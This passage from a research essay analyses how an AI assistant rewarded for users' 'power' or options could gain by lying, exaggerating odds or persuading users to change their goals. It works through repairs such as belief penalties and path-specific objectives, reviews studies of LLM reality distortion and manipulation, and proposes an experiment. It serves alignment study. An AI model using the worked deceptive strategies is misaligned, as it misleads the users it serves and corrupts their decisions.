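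A lower parameter also makes the assistant tell more of the lies that score lower than the truth. Suppose it can make one true statement or any of nine false ones, each scoring 1 bit less than the truth. It tells the truth 78% of the time with a parameter of 5, and only 18% of the time with a parameter of 1.

Soft maximisation therefore works only if telling the truth already scores much higher than misinforming. With a penalty weight of 1 and a parameter of 5, the assistant would choose the original exaggeration over the truth only about 5% of the time.

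The designers could also stop having the assistant maximise power. Heitzig and Potham mention giving the assistant some other task and using long-term power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never falls. Such an assistant would have no reason to exaggerate in order to increase power. But selling the workshop would lower the owner's long-term power, so the constraint could give the assistant a reason to prevent the sale, by lying if necessary.

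To reduce people's dependence on the robot, they also suggest making it assume that, with some small probability, it will start acting at random or even start minimising people's power. This should weaken the incentive to tell lies that need upkeep. In the water tank example, for instance, the gardeners find out once the assistant stops explaining away mismatched pumps. The assumption would help much less in the workshop example, where the lie only has to work once.

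### Taking beliefs out of the score

A more thorough fix is to calculate power as if the user's beliefs were always accurate. In the phone example, individual power is then 0.18 bits whatever the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

The designers have to make this change everywhere in the calculation. Suppose they apply it to the workshop owner's power in each year but still use the owner's actual beliefs to predict whether the owner will sell. The lie no longer lowers this year's power by 0.4 bits, but it still prevents the sale. Lying now gains 5 bits instead of 4.6, so the partial change strengthens the incentive to lie. If the designers also predict the sale as if the owner knew the rules, the truth and the lie both score 17.

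Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for removing one route to a reward. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, and give political beliefs as a possible example. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as staying silent.
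2. Predict how the delicate part would develop after the default action.
3. Score each possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

No path now leads from the action through the delicate part to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control that part under Everitt and colleagues' criterion.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, with a default of staying put, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If they fall in by accident, though, it takes the short path. An assistant built like this might likewise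 exploit a false belief the user already had.

Predicting the default is the hard part. Ideally, designers would simulate what would happen under a policy they trust. If they can't, they can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in a simulated recommender system that earned a point for each click. They treated users' preferences as the delicate part. Each method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

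Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. I doubt this holds for someone who gets most of their information on a subject from one assistant, since they would believe its honest mistakes.

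*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the path-specific method to games in which one player sends a signal and another acts on it. The sender trains in a copy of the game where its signal can't affect the other player's decision. In a war game, the sender's reward then depends only on its own choice, and the honest policy is best. The paper also introduces *shielding*, a more fine-grained method that prevents the agent from learning deceptive policies. Shielding requires a test for whether a policy is deceptive, while the path-specific method only requires specifying which influence to remove.

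### What the assistant stops teaching

The sender in the war game still had a direct reason to be honest. An option-based assistant that only talks has none, because its statements affect the score only through the user. Once the designers stop rewarding that effect, telling the user that the archive is open scores the same as saying that it is locked or saying nothing. The assistant then has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to inform the user, so it would no longer tell the commuter about platform 6.

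Designers could preserve some teaching by treating what the user believes about particular facts as delicate, but not how carefully the user chooses. The assistant would then still gain by labelling the phone lines clearly or waiting until the user isn't in a hurry.

The choice of default beliefs matters too. Suppose the archive really is locked and the assistant unlocks it. If the score assumes that the user believes what they would have believed had the assistant done nothing, the imaginary user still thinks the door is locked and never tries it, so unlocking it adds nothing to the score. Assuming accurate beliefs avoids this, because the imaginary user knows about every door the assistant opens. The default then depends on the assistant's action, which Farquhar and colleagues' method does not allow, but the assistant still can't raise the score by what it says.

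Designers can give the assistant a reason to inform the user again by restoring a small penalty for false beliefs. Because lying no longer raises power, any positive weight on the penalty makes the truth score higher. This also solves the problem of small exaggerations. The weight still affects how often a softly maximising assistant lies. With a weight of 1 and a choice parameter of 5, it would choose the exaggeration over the truth 3% of the time. I think this combination is the best repair for factual beliefs, although it still relies on the assistant's model being right.

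### Comparing the user with how they would have been

If the assistant has no reliable standard of truth, designers could compare the user with how the user would have been if the assistant had done nothing. In 2024, Max Harms proposed such a comparison for people's values while trying to define an AI that people can correct. The AI's score falls as a person's values move away from what they would have been. Harms presented this as a stopgap and acknowledged that it would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy. Harms later withdrew the wider formula that included it because the formula's measure of power was flawed.

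The stopgap works badly for beliefs because it can penalise telling the truth as much as lying. Suppose the archive is open and a user thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Convincing them that it is open and convincing them that it is locked both move their belief 1 bit from where it would have been, so both get the same penalty. Comparing their beliefs with the facts instead would penalise only the lie.

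The penalty can also stop the assistant from protecting the user. If a fraudster is about to convince the user that their bank account is at risk, the user will be deceived if the assistant does nothing. That outcome is the baseline, so the assistant is penalized for a warning that moves the user away from it.

### Learning what the user wants

The largest change is to let the assistant learn the user's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over possible goals with an average that gives more weight to more likely goals. Designers could then adjust how quickly the assistant learns and forgets, to place it anywhere between only expanding options and only pursuing the user's goals.

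In the workshop illustration, suppose the assistant assigns some probability to selling and divides the rest equally among the other three uses. If it keeps these weights for all ten later years, the truth scores higher than the lie once the probability of selling is above about 81%. An owner who has planned for years to sell and retire would probably get an honest answer, but one whom the assistant considers 60% likely to sell would not.

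The repair can fail if the assistant stops using its estimate of what the owner wants when it scores later years. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the owner wanting to sell, but goes back to equal weights for those years. If the weights are scaled so that equal weights give the original scores, the lie scores 17.7 bits and the truth 3, because the assistant scores the owner's retirement as if they still wanted to use the workshop.

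Weighting power by learned goals also gives the assistant a direct reason to change what the user wants. Suppose a user could become a concert pianist with probability 0.2 or a piano teacher with probability 0.9, and is 90% likely to want to be a pianist and 10% likely to want to be a teacher. If the assistant persuades them to reverse these preferences, weighted power rises by 2.6 bits (with ζ = 2), because they now want something they are more likely to achieve. With the plain sum, persuading them does not change their power at that moment.

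Everitt and colleagues proposed learning a model of the person's preferences and then freezing it. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a version of their own method. With the model frozen, the assistant gains nothing by making the pianist want to teach. But if the pianist decides to teach after thinking it over, the assistant keeps helping with the old ambition.

### Whether manipulation has a usable definition

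All the fixes for false beliefs rely on a standard for what the user should believe. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a similar standard for what people should want, and that there may not be one. Without one, a designer can't allow good advice while forbidding manipulation, since both can change a person's goals.

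If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most people would intuitively say that the press came from Bob's will, not Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this intuition treats a person's free will as having no earlier causes. But Ahmed's wishes always have causes, such as his biology, his upbringing and the people he talks to. The better an AI can predict how Ahmed will respond to each possible remark, the less sense it makes to call some of his decisions purely his own.

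People also tend to call influence "counsel" if they like the result and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes worries that an AI could do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards its own goal while classifying each step as helpful advice.

As one remedy, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. This is close to removing a path from the objective, and it has a similar drawback. Byrnes wants AI to explain new and unintuitive ideas, which it can't do well if it is indifferent to whether people understand them. A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. That seems a better target than silence, though someone would still have to measure understanding separately from agreement.

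Cannell was less worried about changes to people's minds. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell expected an AI that maximises people's empowerment to change some aspects of their minds eventually, but thought the changes would probably be in their long-term interest, because power is useful for almost any goal. Byrnes objected in the comments that such an AI might brainwash someone into being more power-hungry. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would get better results by creating wealth for the person directly. That may be true of an AI that can act freely in the world, but an assistant that can only talk can't create wealth for the person directly.

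Cannell was more cautious in a comment on Byrnes's essay, saying that empowering people is not the same as leaving them unmanipulated, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase someone's long-term potential. Cannell compared this to parenting and said that any approach to alignment would face the same trade-off. I think this concedes the main point, that the objective itself doesn't rule out manipulation.

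Harms defended the stopgap by distinguishing values from plans. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there but not what they value, so the stopgap allows it. Telling them intense stories about pigs suffering may change how much they care about pigs, which the stopgap is meant to prevent. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism might be overstated, but thought the distinction was too abstract to build into the brain-like AI the essay is about.

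### How far the objection reaches

The objection has much less force for factual beliefs, because a designer needs no theory of free will to penalise an assistant for causing a false belief about whether the shop is open. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay made a similar point, describing deception as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead someone to form false beliefs and act on them to the deceiver's benefit. Byrnes replied that a particular example might not explicitly involve free will, but that people's wider idea of manipulation still depends on it. Both can be right, since misinforming is only one part of what people call manipulation.

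Truth also doesn't determine which facts the user should hear first or think about most. An assistant could tell the workshop's owner several true and moving stories about people who were lonely after they retired. If the owner then overestimates how common such loneliness is, the assistant has caused a false belief, which an auditor can check against the statistics. But the stories could also make the owner care more about loneliness without causing any false belief about how common it is.

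This matters even when the score sums over all possible goals. Changing the owner's current goal doesn't raise the score directly, but it can change what the owner does next. Suppose the stories put the owner off selling entirely. The owner could still sell if they wanted to, so this year's power stays at 2 bits, and keeping the workshop adds another 20. The total is 22 bits, more than the lie about planning rules would score. This works only if the behaviour model lets the assistant's words affect how often people pursue each goal.

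The table compares the three choices in the workshop example under different objectives. It assumes that the owner already knows the rules allow a sale and would believe the lie with 99% confidence. Scores are in bits.

| Objective | Truth | Lie about planning rules | Persuading the owner not to want a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum of bits | 17 | 21.6 | 22 |
| With a penalty for false beliefs (weight 1) | 17 | 14.9 | 22 |
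| As if beliefs were accurate | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| With lasting learned goals (95% sure the owner wants to sell) | 21.3 | 17.7 | 22 |
| With beliefs and wants both fixed at the default | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Only the last objective removes the reward for persuasion, but it also removes any reward for helping the owner think the decision through. Requiring consent might preserve some of that help. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed that an AI need only be honest when it changes someone's predictions, but should get explicit permission before changing their preferences. Another pointed out that people sometimes agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated.

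## How to measure whether a trained assistant misinforms users

The calculations so far predict what an assistant will say if training makes it maximise its score exactly. Real training is less exact, so an auditor also has to test the finished assistant with users.

An auditor needs the user's beliefs before and after the conversation, the true figures, and a record of what the user then manages to do. In the phone line example, the right line works 80% of the time and the wrong one 40%. Suppose a caller starts out believing 70% and 50%, so each estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the assistant exaggerates and the caller believes its figures of 95% and 5%, the average error grows to 25 points. But the caller also chooses the right line more often. With β = 5, their chance of getting through rises from 69% to 80%, compared with 75% if the assistant tells the truth. An auditor who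 measured only success would therefore rank the exaggerating assistant above the honest one.

The test also needs a comparison assistant that starts from the same model and differs only in its reward. Language models produce false statements for many reasons, including gaps in knowledge and a tendency to agree with users. If one assistant consistently distorts users' beliefs more than the other, the difference must come from the reward.

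### A coding assistant trained for empowerment

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (ICML 2026) comes closest to training a language model on an option-based objective. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant that suggests the next piece of a program. When a programmer writes predictable code, their typing has little influence on the final program, so the assistant should write that code for them and stop where they have a real choice to make.

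To build the training data, the researchers cut a program at a random point and have a language model estimate how probable the rest is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ π(continuation | program so far) < η

where π is the model's probability and η is a threshold. They then train the assistant to suggest that continuation. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the whole continuation had to have a probability above 2^−0.32, or about 80%. If each token (a word or part of a word) is 95% likely, the suggestion stops after four tokens. In the study with people η was 4, which lowers the limit to about 6% and would allow 54 such tokens.

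The left-hand side of the formula is linked to empowerment by an upper bound. It roughly estimates, from a single sample, the entropy of what the programmer writes next, and the mutual information between that text and the later program can't exceed this entropy.

This estimate doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The training programs were another language model's attempts at 4,138 programming problems, including failed attempts, so a predictable mistake counts as much as a predictable correct line. But the assistant only imitates existing text and never learns from the effect of its suggestions on anyone, so it can't discover that a false statement is rewarded. Even a perfectly honest Empower assistant would therefore be weak evidence about the honesty of one that learns by trial and error from a power score.

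Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants preferred the Empower assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative increase of 31%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from it, about 10 characters per suggestion compared with 13.

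The study didn't measure what participants believed about their programs, so it provides no evidence on whether those beliefs were accurate. It measured what users achieved only in simulation, by running the finished programs on test cases. A measure of belief would be easy to add. Participants could predict what a program will print for a given input before running it, and their predictions could then be compared with the actual output.

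### False beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* covers about 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines *reality distortion potential* as a conversation's potential to give the user distorted beliefs about reality, and rates it on four levels. At "none", the assistant gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. At "mild", it lets a minor error pass, and at "moderate", it supports a questionable belief. At "severe", it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

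A small model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then gave each conversation seven ratings, for the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors such as dependence. The researchers compared the model's ratings with a human labeller's on 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion.

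Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, moderate potential in about 1 in 245, and mild potential in about 1 in 60. Its figures by topic also include potential distortion of users' value judgements and actions. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software.

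The most common mechanism was agreeing too readily with what the user believed, and outright fabrication was rare. An auditor who checks only the assistant's own claims would miss many of these cases. The most common subject was what other people think or feel. The greenhouse and water tank examples also depend on beliefs about other people, which are hard to check from a transcript.

The researchers looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The percentage is probably an underestimate, because users seldom come back to report what they did.

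Users' ratings were a poor guide to these problems. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have acted on a false belief. Users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to rate the conversation poorly. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

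Developers often reward assistants using a *preference model*, which predicts which responses people will like. The study also includes a small test of this training signal. The researchers assembled 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. This did not change the share of disempowering responses much. An auditor could test an option-based score the same way, by picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt and counting how often it is false. This takes much less computation than training an assistant.

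### Planted errors and measured beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, a model has to judge what is true. *HumanAgencyBench* avoids this problem by planting the errors. A language model wrote 500 messages full of information, each containing one false claim. The simulated user asks for nothing, so the assistant has to correct the claim unprompted. Each response starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. Twenty assistants from 2024 and 2025 scored 30.7% on average, though this isn't the share of errors they corrected. Typically, an assistant neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it, which is closer to withholding information than to misinforming the user.

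Another part of the benchmark tests whether assistants manipulate users' values. The simulated user has an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, and must trade it off against something conventional, such as money. An assistant loses points for steering the user towards the money. The average score was 41.6%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst here, scoring 23.3%. If an assistant persuades the workshop owner not to want to sell, measuring the owner's factual beliefs might detect nothing, so an auditor needs a test like this.

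OpenAI's o3 model graded all the responses. As a check, 468 people graded 900 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So the model is a reasonable judge of what assistants write. But the benchmark uses only simulated users, so it can't show what a real person would believe afterwards.

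*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversations with GPT-4o changed people's beliefs. The 1,035 participants discussed an everyday question with the model, such as whether to start investing, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conditions, the model's instructions contained a hidden aim, either harmful, such as getting the user to spend more, or benign. Harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while benign aims had no clear effect. Giving the model personal details about the participant made no significant difference.

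The researchers then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could have identified the conversations that changed people's minds. They applied nine scores from earlier work to all 1,035 conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness tracked the size of the belief change, with a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for a rating of truthfulness was 0.004. These tools may still identify manipulative language correctly, but such language often doesn't change beliefs, and subtler language can.

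Models did better when asked to predict each participant's new rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. According to the paper's summary, models underestimate how far beliefs move, but in the detailed results GPT-4o underestimated it while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it. An auditor could use such predictions to choose which conversations to study, but they are too inaccurate to replace asking people.

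The study measured how far participants' beliefs moved, not whether they became less accurate. One statement participants rated was that overworking can improve life outcomes, and nobody can say what the correct rating is. The researchers also relied on participants' own ratings and did not observe their behavior afterwards.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Beliefs before and after | Truth | What users then did | Comparison assistant with another objective |
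|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Not measured | Program tests, in simulation | Suggestions accepted and deleted; problems solved in simulation | Yes, including versions trained to imitate code |
| *Who’s in Charge?* | Only what users wrote in the chat | A model's judgement | Only what users mentioned | No, apart from the preference-model test |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | No real users | Known, because the error is planted | No real users | No, it compares existing assistants |
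| Shen and colleagues | Measured from 0 to 100 | Not defined | Not measured | No, one model with different instructions |

Developers train deployed assistants mostly on human feedback and examples based on written guidelines, and they don't use option-based objectives. The studies of existing assistants therefore show how to measure misinforming and how common it may be, but they provide no evidence that a reward for options causes it.

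A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains an agent on an option-based objective and lets it send false messages. The closest is *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which uses Disempower-Grid to compare assistants that maximise a user's empowerment with assistants that infer the user's goal. This is the right kind of comparison, but the assistants affect people only physically. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham called for tests of their own objective with human subjects.

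### A proposed experiment

The phone lines and the greenhouse would make good test environments because researchers can calculate in advance which message scores highest. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Give the assistant the true facts in every round, so that a false statement can't be an honest mistake. Vary the facts between rounds so that it can't memorise one answer.
2. Give each simulated user a goal that the assistant can't see. The user states their beliefs, receives a message, states their beliefs again and then acts.
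3. Train three copies of one language model by trial and error. Reward the first for the user's power, using Heitzig and Potham's measure, and the second for whether the user reaches their actual goal. For the third, calculate power as if beliefs were accurate and subtract a small penalty for false beliefs.
4. Keep a fourth copy without this training, to show how often the original model makes false statements anyway.

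The second copy shows which lies come from users' errors rather than from the reward for options. To tell the two causes apart, researchers also need a version of the test with twenty phone lines, each reaching a different department, where only the first copy has a reason to deny that some lines are open.

The table lists the predictions, using the figures from the earlier illustrations. The third copy should tell the truth in every row.

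| Environment | False message | Gain in power per user (bits) | User's chance of success, truth → lie | Who has a reason to send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two phone lines, β = 5 | The lines work 95% and 5% of the time | 0.16 | 75% → 80% | First and second copies |
| Two phone lines, fixed error rate | The same | 0 | No change | Neither |
| Twenty phone lines, β = 2 | Fourteen lines are closed | 0.44 | 28% → 18% | First copy only |
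| Greenhouse, β = 5 | The other person is certain to join | 0.23 | 74% → 80% | First and second copies |
| Water tank | The other person will match what you do | 2.83 | 30% → 80% | First and second copies |

The second row is the most important check. It keeps the facts and possible messages from the first row and changes only the kind of error the caller makes. If the first copy exaggerates much more to callers with β = 5 than to callers with a fixed error rate, the reward is the likely cause. If it exaggerates equally to both, the habit may come from the original model. This is a real possibility because Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models tend to add their bias to the numbers they report even without special training.

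In the greenhouse case, the assistant's predictions about who will join should be compared with what people do after both have heard their messages, since the messages affect whether they join. Suppose each person starts out thinking the other is 30% likely to join. With β = 5, each joins 34% of the time if the assistant says nothing, and 87% of the time if it tells both that the other is 87% likely to join. That prediction is accurate, but comparing it with what happens when the assistant says nothing would record an error of 53 points. Telling both that the other is "certain to join" overstates the probability by 8 points, because people who hear this join 92% of the time. Claims about the present, such as "Omar has already signed up", should be checked against the facts at the moment the assistant makes them.

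In the water tank version, researchers should also ask each gardener what the other would do if they opened their own pump, because the lie creates a false belief about that response.

Simulated users believe whatever the researchers program them to believe, so the next stage needs human participants. They could call imaginary firms on a computer and earn a small payment for each call that gets through. Some would talk to the first copy and others to the third, and everyone would estimate each line's chance of working before and after the conversation. At the end, researchers would tell them about the false statements, as Shen and colleagues did with their hidden aims. Researchers could also use the calls from participants who received true figures to test whether people make fewer errors when the options look further apart, since the whole incentive to exaggerate depends on this.

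In Shen and colleagues' study, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If errors vary as much in the proposed study, it needs about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Eighteen people who each try both assistants, as in the Empower study, would be enough to detect only a difference of about 15 points. Differences in success are harder to detect, because distinguishing a 75% success rate from an 80% one takes about 1,500 calls per group. With 300 people per group, each person would have to make at least five calls.

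Some tests should also last as long as real use does. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser rewarded for users' approval does best by never building up their reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but by building it up if they last 16. The reward is defined the same way in both cases. A message can also increase reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so checking the advice one message at a time wouldn't detect the increase. Researchers should train and test an assistant meant for daily use over many conversations with the same user, and record how often that user follows its advice without checking it.
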